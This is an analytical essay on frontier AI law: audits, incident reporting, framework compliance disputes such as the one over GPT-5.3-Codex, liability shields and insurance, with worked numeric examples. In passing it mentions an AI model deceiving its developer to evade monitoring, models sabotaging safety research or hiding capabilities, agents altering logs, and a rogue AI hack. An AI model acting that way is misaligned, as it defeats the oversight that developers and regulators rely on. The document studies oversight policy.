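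The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. It must also describe any "material deviations", explain them and give the reasons for them. The Act doesn't define either phrase. On an ordinary reading, a developer complies substantially if it does what matters most and its lapses don't defeat the purpose of the rules. To reach that conclusion, an auditor would need evidence that

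- the published framework covers all ten topics;
- the people and systems it describes exist and work as described;
- the developer followed it when making actual decisions, such as whether to release a model;
- the required reports appeared on time and match internal records;
- the remaining lapses aren't material, either separately or together.

The number of lapses is a poor guide to whether they are material. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will try to break out of each new model's test environment, then skips this for one model out of 20. The lapse may be minor if that model was small and had no internet access. But if it was the developer's most capable model at hacking, the auditor should probably report a material deviation, even though the developer kept its promise for the other 19.

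Random checks can miss such lapses. If a developer breaks its procedures in one of every 20 safety decisions, an auditor who checks 30 decisions at random has about a 21% chance of finding no problem. Checking 59 would reduce that chance to 5%. It would make more sense for auditors to check every decision about the most dangerous models and sample the rest at random.

A favourable report doesn't protect the developer from penalties. The penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and doesn't contain the word "substantially". The Attorney General could therefore seek a penalty for a single lapse that the auditor considered minor, although the amount has to reflect the severity of the lapse. An unfavourable report would help the state find possible violations, but it isn't a violation in itself.

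The state may not see the whole report, because the developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must publish the redacted version and send it to officials within 30 days. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version until five years after it withdraws the model, so an investigator might still obtain it by other legal means.

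Illinois will let developers comply with a designated federal standard instead of its own requirements. Wilson Sonsini notes that this option is broader than those in California and New York, which cover only incident reporting, but that the federal standard would have to require equivalent audits. SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would shield developers from some liability. Under that bill, developers could agree to follow the EU's safety and security requirements instead of the bill's own rules on safety plans.

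California is also building an auditing system, but a voluntary one. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations from January 2027. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out audits covered by the law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, arguing that national and international standards are still developing and that separate Californian standards could add to the confusion.

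### A plan can be easy to follow and still fail

A compliance audit compares what the developer did with what it promised, and need not establish whether the promise was good enough. Suppose one company promises ten weeks of outside testing for each model and completes eight, while another promises one week and completes it. The first company has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, but the second has complied, even though its models received an eighth as much testing.

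Judging whether a plan is adequate means judging whether its precautions would prevent a catastrophe, which takes different evidence from checking compliance. An auditor might hire skilled attackers to test the containment, or look for dangers that the plan doesn't mention. Cooley expects AI audits to include verifying that safeguards work. But the Illinois statute requires recommendations only on improving the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", so an auditor could meet its legal duties without checking whether the safeguards would stop a determined agent.

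The law requires each framework to describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company, and how it uses third parties to assess the safeguards' effectiveness. An auditor can check that the developer carried out the review it promised, but has little to check if the developer promised only a superficial one.

Audits may encourage companies to promise less. Cooley warns that audit reports could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits, because they reveal gaps between written policies and actual practice. A company can close the gap by improving its practice, but writing a less ambitious policy is usually cheaper. Publishing the frameworks discourages this somewhat, since customers and rivals can compare them.

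### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, officials were not publicly known to have penalized any developer under these laws for a safety procedure violation that caused no harm. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and on 1 September it sent requests for information on safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies, Mills reports. Such requests are an early step in enforcement and don't imply wrongdoing.

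California could enforce SB 53 throughout 2026, but the law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. The California Attorney General sued under unfair competition and public nuisance law instead.

A developer may not have to report such an attack under the three states' nearly identical definitions of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. No one died or was injured in the attack on Hugging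 Face, so a state would have to prove all the elements of the fourth kind. Developers therefore don't have to report many of the near misses from which a regulator could learn most about their containment.

Developers have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The EU's Code covers more of the smaller incidents. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is hurt.

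An incident too minor to report could still show that a developer had broken its framework, since the framework must cover risks from internal use. The state would have to identify a specific promise that the developer didn't keep. If the promise were "We test dangerous models in secure environments", the state and the developer would argue about what counts as secure. A promise that no model under test can reach the internet would be much easier to enforce, because a single connection would break it.

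### The meaning of "in conjunction with"

The best-known allegation that a company broke its framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that risk level but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing it.

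OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. OpenAI included this clarification in the safety report it published with the model.

The two readings differ only for a model that is dangerous at hacking but lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI's defence works only if GPT-5.3-Codex was such a model. An official would have to decide what the framework meant and then establish how long the model could work on its own, which is difficult without an agreed measure. The allegation shows that outsiders could read the published text as a stricter promise than the company says it made, but not that the release was unsafe or that OpenAI broke the law.

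OpenAI also said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high-risk threshold, but treated it as high-risk because it couldn't rule this out. That is sensible, but if a precautionary classification triggers expensive duties, a developer has a reason to wait for proof before classifying a model as high-risk. A framework can avoid this by making the duties depend on whether the company can rule out the danger, so that the company gains nothing by declining to call the model high-risk.

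A promise precise enough to enforce must state which models it covers, which safeguards they need, by what date those safeguards must work, and which records will prove that they do. It must also state what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's framework, people were left arguing about when a safeguard was required before they could check whether it existed.

Developers write the frameworks themselves, and they may prefer vague language because precise promises make breaches easier to prove. A legislature could counter this by borrowing from contract law, where courts often interpret ambiguous text against the party that drafted it. Judges might hesitate to do this when the result is a penalty, since they usually want people to have fair warning of what the law forbids. A regulator could give that warning by reviewing frameworks before they take effect and sending back any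 clause with two plausible meanings.

### Blocking a model because of what it might do

None of the three state laws explicitly allows officials to stop the release of a model because it is too dangerous. Two federal proposals would, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill that would allow the government to block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* described the draft in October 2026, citing Politico. An independent evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as this didn't affect the evaluator's independence. Anthropic said the bill reflected proposals it had been making to lawmakers since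 June.

A group of senators is negotiating another bill, which would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block models it judged unsafe, though developers could challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized these terms in September from a Reuters report. At the time, the senators hadn't published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. The draft would also override state AI laws, so depending on its wording, it could end Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

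Under these proposals, the government would judge developers by inputs and test results, although the references to deaths and damage make the proposals appear outcome-based. The government would have to act before anyone had died, so it would need to prove a forecast. Its evidence would be how the model performed in tests, how well the safeguards resisted attack, how securely the company stored the model and who would be able to use it. The government would need the developer's cooperation to get most of this evidence. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, has said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

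The state laws use thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion to define the risks a framework must address, so a developer that overestimates a risk adds a few unnecessary pages to its framework. Anthropic's draft bill uses nearly the same figures to determine whether the government can stop a release, so a mistaken forecast could cost a company months of sales or allow a dangerous model to be released.

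The law would need to specify how likely the harm must be, since few people could rule out a catastrophe for any advanced model. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new models would cause a catastrophe if released, and that a test flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so a flagged model would have only a 27% chance of being dangerous. If a court required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government would lose. But if a catastrophe would cause $1 billion of damage, the expected harm from releasing a flagged model would be about $270 million, which could easily justify a delay that cost $50 million.

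If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, a model that both tests flagged would have about an 87% chance of being dangerous. But if the government could block a model only after two flags, about four of the 20 dangerous models would get through, compared with two under a single test. If the same team ran both tests using the same methods, the tests would also tend to make the same mistakes, and the probability would be lower than 87%.

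Nobody would learn from experience how accurate the forecasts were. The public never finds out whether a blocked model would have caused a catastrophe, and if the government allows a release and nothing happens, that is little evidence that the model was safe. The government could learn more by continuing to study blocked models under strict containment, and by checking whether the tests had predicted the near misses of the models it allowed.

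## Combining required precautions with liability and insurance

A law can require precautions and also make the developer pay if a catastrophe happens anyway. Road safety already works this way, since police fine drivers for speeding and courts make careless drivers pay for crashes. Donald Wittman's 1977 article *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* treated the choice between regulation and liability as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs, which depends largely on the cost of each.

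Some precautions are easier to check than others, so a regulator can use both required precautions and liability on the same company. An inspector can easily time a drill in which a developer halts a model. It is much harder to check whether the engineers chose the most revealing tests for a new model, but the prospect of paying for a disaster may influence that choice even if nobody checks it.

### Four considerations for an AI developer

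Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares the two methods on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

The developer usually knows best which precautions will work, which is a reason to prefer liability to required precautions. But an intelligence agency may know more than any company about which foreign governments are trying to steal model weights, so the state has good reason to set some security requirements itself.

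Ability to pay favours input duties for catastrophes, since a penalty cap makes the developer ignore any harm beyond it.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours input duties, though less clearly. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by rogue AI agents, or how careful companies must be. The developer and the business that deploys an agent both shape its behaviour, so each can blame the other. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Drexel University law professor Anat Lior argues more optimistically that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. That reasoning works when everyone can see what the AI did, but it would be much less useful if a terrorist had got advice from a chatbot and deleted the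 conversation.

Liability usually costs less to administer than required precautions, but the saving is small when there are so few developers to inspect. If inspections cost $5 million a year per developer, inspecting ten developers would cost $50 million a year. Cutting just one developer's yearly risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year.

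For everyday errors, the developer can afford to pay and the customer knows whom to sue, so liability can be the main form of accountability. For catastrophes, required precautions are better on most points, but the developer's knowledge of the risks is still a reason to keep liability as well. Shavell concluded that combining the two is often best.

### Adding liability to a list of precautions

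Suppose the $100 million of care in the running example consists of two precautions. One is on the regulator's list, costs $75 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. The other, a repair that only the developer's engineers know about, costs $25 million and cuts the risk by 0.3 points. Together they reduce the risk from 1% to 0.1%. The developer can lose at most $10 billion. Assume for now that it has to pay whenever it causes a catastrophe, however careful it was.

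With liability alone, the developer compares each precaution's price with the expected penalties it avoids:

unlisted: 0.003 × $10 billion = $30 million, which is more than $25 million

listed: 0.006 × $10 billion = $60 million, which is less than $75 million

It takes the unlisted precaution and skips the listed one. An input duty adds the listed one.

| Arrangement | Precautions taken | Yearly spending | Yearly risk | Average yearly harm if a catastrophe does $1 trillion of damage |
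|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | $0 | 1% | $10 billion |
| Liability alone | Unlisted | $25 million | 0.7% | $7 billion |
| Input duty alone | Listed | $75 million | 0.4% | $4 billion |
| Input duty and liability | Both | $100 million | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| Input duty and liability, with a full compliance defence | Listed | $75 million | 0.4% | $4 billion |

A compliance defence excuses a developer from some or all liability if it performed its input duties. In the last row, the defence removes all liability, so a developer that took the listed precaution owes nothing after a catastrophe and has no financial reason to take the other one. The defence saves the developer $25 million a year and costs the public an average of $3 billion.

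The combination doesn't always work this well. If the unlisted precaution cost $35 million, liability would not induce the developer to take it, and the regulator would have to find out about it and add it to the list.

### Uncertainty about what courts will require

Under a negligence rule, a developer may not know how much care a court will expect. In their 1990 article *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson found that this uncertainty can lead people to take too little care or too much, and that regulation can correct the problem.

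For example, suppose that the developer can lose $12 billion and that a careful court would expect both precautions. If the developer is sure of this, it takes both for $100 million, because taking only the unlisted one would cost $109 million ($25 million for the precaution and $84 million in expected penalties). If it thinks a court would penalize an omission only three times in four, the expected penalties fall to $63 million, and taking only the unlisted precaution becomes the cheapest choice at $88 million.

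If an input duty requires the listed precaution, the developer has to spend the $75 million regardless. It would still expect to pay $36 million a year in penalties if it took only that precaution. It can avoid those penalties by spending another $25 million, so it takes both precautions.

In this example, the regulator requires only partial care but gets full care. Similarly, Kolstad and colleagues found in their model that regulators should require less care when regulation is combined with negligence liability than when it is used alone.

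### The case for excusing developers who comply

Developers have good reason to want a compliance defence, because a company that did everything the law required can still face a jury that knows how the accident happened, and a missing precaution looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time.

Suppose a developer has taken both precautions, and a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage. A third precaution would cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.09%, preventing an average of $1 million of harm a year at a cost of $4 million. But if there is a 50% chance that a jury would find the developer careless for omitting it, the omission carries an expected liability of $5 million a year, so the developer buys the precaution anyway. A compliance defence would prevent this waste. It would also help investors and insurers predict what the developer might owe.

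The argument gets weaker as the harm grows. If the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage, the third precaution prevents $100 million of harm a year and is well worth buying. The developer can lose only a hundredth of what the public would lose, so it is much more likely to take too little care than too much. A full defence makes the most sense for moderate harms that an expert regulator has already covered with detailed rules.

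Shavell argued in 1984 that complying with safety rules should not automatically excuse a company from liability, because some companies can cheaply do more than the rules require. He also thought that breaking a rule should not always count as negligence, since a rule written for a whole industry will suit some companies badly.

American negligence law has long expected people to take precautions beyond the customary ones. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. If following industry practice had been a full defence, it would have excused the absence of this unlisted precaution.

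A partial defence can keep some of the predictability without removing the incentive to take unlisted precautions. Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes that a compliant developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. In the running example, a developer that takes only the listed precaution has a 0.4% yearly chance of a catastrophe. If victims always overcame the presumption, the expected penalty would be $40 million, so the developer will spend $25 million on the unlisted precaution if it thinks they would succeed more than 62.5% of the time. Victims might succeed by producing an internal message in which an engineer recommended the repair.

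The law could instead reduce what compliant developers owe. If they remain liable for every catastrophe, the reduction in this example can't exceed a sixth, because the unlisted precaution is worth taking only if the penalty is at least $8.3 billion. A third version would excuse a developer only for omitting precautions that it had proposed to the regulator and the regulator had rejected. That would reward developers for sharing what they know. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some states offer safe harbours to companies that follow risk-management practices such as the federal NIST framework. Such a general framework leaves many precautions unlisted, so following it would not be a suitable basis for a full defence.

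### Illinois's proposed shield

SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, offered something close to a full defence in exchange for very little. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill's formal title, a developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" if it

- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
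- had published a safety and security protocol, and had followed it before releasing the model;
- had published a transparency report when it released the model.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

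The bill required the developer to follow its protocol as well as publish it, although PPC Land (2026) describes publication as enough. This condition was weak because the developer wrote the protocol, which had to summarize its tests, danger thresholds and safeguards but did not have to meet any minimum standard. The developer also had to follow the protocol only before release, so it could apparently have abandoned the monitoring it had promised for after release and kept the shield, unless a court found this reckless. It did not have to publish anything if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

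Suppose the documents cost $1 million and commit the developer to neither precaution from the running example. Without the shield, the developer would take the unlisted precaution and expect to spend $95 million a year, including $70 million in penalties. With the shield, it could take no precautions and spend only the $1 million on documents. The yearly risk would rise from 0.7% to 1%.

The exception for recklessness might prevent this. Taking precautions would become cheaper than taking none if the developer thought a court was more than 25% likely to find it reckless. But recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, since it usually requires showing that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

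A liability shield with a more expensive condition could have improved on liability alone. If the bill had required the listed precaution in exchange for the shield, the developer would have taken it, because $75 million is less than $95 million. The yearly risk would then have fallen to 0.4%. The bill's option of following the EU's safety and security requirements was closer to such a condition, but a developer could always choose an easier option.

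The liability shield also applied to the wrong harms. It would have protected a developer whose model caused 100 deaths, but not one whose model caused 99, who could have faced an ordinary negligence claim. Yet the concern that liability makes developers too cautious is least convincing for the largest disasters.

Critics focused on how little SB 3444 demanded. Lior said that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Weil, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, said that the bill gave near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". PPC Land reports that even Cunningham told Politico that the final version was very unlikely to include sweeping relief from liability.

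OpenAI had supported the bill. A company spokesperson said in April that it supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from OpenAI's global affairs team, testified for the bill and warned about inconsistent state rules. The company had already raised this concern in August 2025, when Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California's governor to let developers meet state requirements by meeting federal or international ones.

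According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing in May that OpenAI did not support the liability shield. She said the company had backed the bill to encourage consistent national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the shield as an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept entirely, because the shield was the bill's central provision and the sponsor had called the bill an OpenAI initiative. But the change mattered in practice, because OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, with its compulsory audits.

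The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 315 became law instead, but it gives injured people no way to sue, according to Legal Examiner (2026).

### Making developers easier to sue

Several proposals in Congress would increase outcome liability. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

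Making lawsuits easier for victims to win can restore a developer's incentive to take precautions. In the running example, the unlisted precaution saves the developer $30 million a year only if victims always win. If they win three times in four, it saves $22.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. A law that raised victims' chances of winning above five in six would make the precaution worthwhile again.

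Such a law could not replace the input duty, because the penalty cap would still make the listed precaution unprofitable. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without requiring victims to prove a defect, but it has the same limitation. Criminal liability for individual managers can go further, because a prison sentence can deter them even if the company can pay very little.

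Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. They may be right about harms that developers can pay for and victims can trace. For catastrophes, the arithmetic supports the Institute for Law & AI's recommendation that Congress combine duties to test and monitor with joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible company. The institute also suggests limiting indemnification clauses, which powerful developers can use to pass their liability to other companies.

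### Insurance that depends on precautions

Insurance can also move liability away from the developer. If an insurer covered the whole $10 billion for a fixed premium, the developer would have no financial reason to take either precaution. The insurer can avoid this by charging less to developers that take more care. The unlisted precaution reduces expected claims by $30 million a year, so an insurer that can verify it could offer a discount of that size. The developer would then spend $25 million on the precaution to get the discount.

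An insurer that can't verify the precaution has to leave the developer with part of the loss. The developer takes the precaution only if it would bear at least $8.3 billion of the loss, so the insurer can cover no more than $1.7 billion. With better monitoring, the insurer can cover more of the loss without making the developer less careful.

Compulsory insurance can also raise the penalty cap. If the law required $20 billion of coverage and the insurer priced it accurately, the listed precaution would reduce the premium by $120 million a year, and the developer would take the precaution without an input duty. Any coverage requirement above $12.5 billion would be enough to make the developer take it.

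*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether insurers would make frontier AI safer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the article. In his framework, insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. To prevent losses, the insurer can, for instance, monitor the policyholder, refuse cover to companies that don't follow a standard, or pay for safety research.

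Trout thinks the potential benefit of insurance is greatest for catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers already punish a company for a faulty product, but market pressure does little to protect anyone else. AI developers are also racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and one company's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer could correct some of these problems by charging for risks the developers overlook.

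He doesn't expect this to happen without legislation, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Insurers may be growing more cautious about AI in general. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

Trout therefore favours a narrow, deep and restrictive insurance mandate. It would apply to a few major developers, cover only catastrophic risks, and bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they would leave the risk with the developer. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialized insurer, known as a mutual. Each would have a reason to care about the others' precautions, because it would help to pay for their disasters. Competing insurers, by contrast, sometimes underprice risk to win customers.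 However, a few developers running their own insurer might agree to be lenient with one another.

An insurer would have to set premiums for a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout addresses this objection and includes case studies of how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. In the running example, an imperfect price can still be useful. Suppose the insurer believes the listed precaution is half as effective as it really is. With $20 billion of cover, the discount would be $60 million, too small to persuade the developer. With $30 billion, it would be $90 million, which is enough. High limits can therefore compensate for some pricing errors, but they also make an insurer that charged too little more likely to fail after a catastrophe.

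Trout also reviews evidence from critics of regulation by insurance, who have found cases where insurers failed to coordinate or where they encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. AI insurers could repeat these failures, so an insurance mandate is a weak substitute for state inspections.

The United States combines required precautions with liability and insurance for nuclear power. Regulators license and inspect the plants, operators must carry insurance, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their liability. PPC Land reports that the industry's insurance pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to seek certification. Weil warns against copying the cap without the regulation. He told Politico that scientists understand reasonably well how to prevent nuclear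 disasters but have no such consensus about AI.

### Controls in policies and customer contracts

Cyber insurers already make cover depend on specific controls. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. According to Travelers, the manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers concluded that only the firewall had this protection. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers had required the control but apparently did not check it until there was a claim.

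An AI insurer could check precautions earlier. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines an audit with technical tests, and the company links insurance to certification. The tests are the more valuable part because an insurer that relies on application forms learns only what the customer chose to write.

Customer agreements can use the same structure. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any resulting judgments. The promise applies only if the customer used the guardrails and content filters built into the product.

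A customer can also tie payment to the developer's precautions. Suppose a hospital group has an outside team try to break out of the developer's test environment four times a year, and withholds $2 million of its fee each time the team succeeds. If a careless developer fails half of these drills and a careful one fails 5%, care saves the developer an average of $3.6 million a year, far less than the $100 million it costs. But if 30 customers had the same clause and shared the results of one series of drills, care would save the developer $108 million a year, even if no accident ever happened.

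But customers have little reason to go to this trouble for strangers. A hospital will bargain for protection against the failure of its own computers, but probably not against a model helping someone attack another country. Contracts are therefore better at enforcing precautions that protect both customers and strangers, such as containment, than those that protect only strangers.

### When the missing control did not cause the loss

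Suppose a developer's insurance policy requires a containment test by an outside party every quarter. The developer skips one, and a month later a bribed employee steals customer records, causing $500 million in losses. The test would not have prevented the theft, but the developer broke a condition of its coverage by skipping it.

English insurance law used to excuse insurers from paying when a policyholder broke a promised precaution, even if the breach had not contributed to the loss. In *De Hahn v Hartley*, a case from 1786, a ship's owner had promised that it would sail from Liverpool with at least 50 crew. It left with 46 and picked up six more in Wales within hours. An enemy captured it much later in the voyage, with a full crew aboard, and the insurer still did not have to pay.

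The UK's Insurance Act 2015 is more lenient. If a term is meant to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, the insurer can't rely on a breach when the policyholder shows that it could not have increased the risk of the actual loss in the circumstances in which it occurred, so the developer would probably recover its $500 million. In New York, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of a loss that the policy covers. That rule could be worse for the developer, because skipping a containment test may increase the risk of some covered losses even though it had nothing to do with this one.

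The informativeness principle implies that the missed test should still have consequences, because it is evidence of carelessness whether or not it caused the theft. But refusing a $500 million claim makes their size depend on luck. If the yearly chance of such a theft is 1%, refusal amounts to an average penalty of $5 million. Adding $5 million to the premium whenever the developer misses a test would create the same incentive with much less risk for the developer. The insurer would need to learn about missed tests as they happen, for example by having the testers report to it directly.

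The strict rule has the advantage that nobody has to work out what caused the loss, which could be difficult after an AI incident, especially if agents had altered the logs. The 2015 Act partly addresses this difficulty by making the policyholder prove that the breach was irrelevant, which gives a developer another reason to keep reliable records.

Refusing a claim because of a developer's lapse can also hurt victims, who couldn't have prevented the lapse but lose their compensation if the developer can't pay. In many countries, compulsory car insurance avoids this by requiring the insurer to pay the victim first, then letting it recover the money from a driver who broke the policy's terms. An insurance mandate for AI developers could use the same rule, although the insurer might recover very little after a catastrophe.
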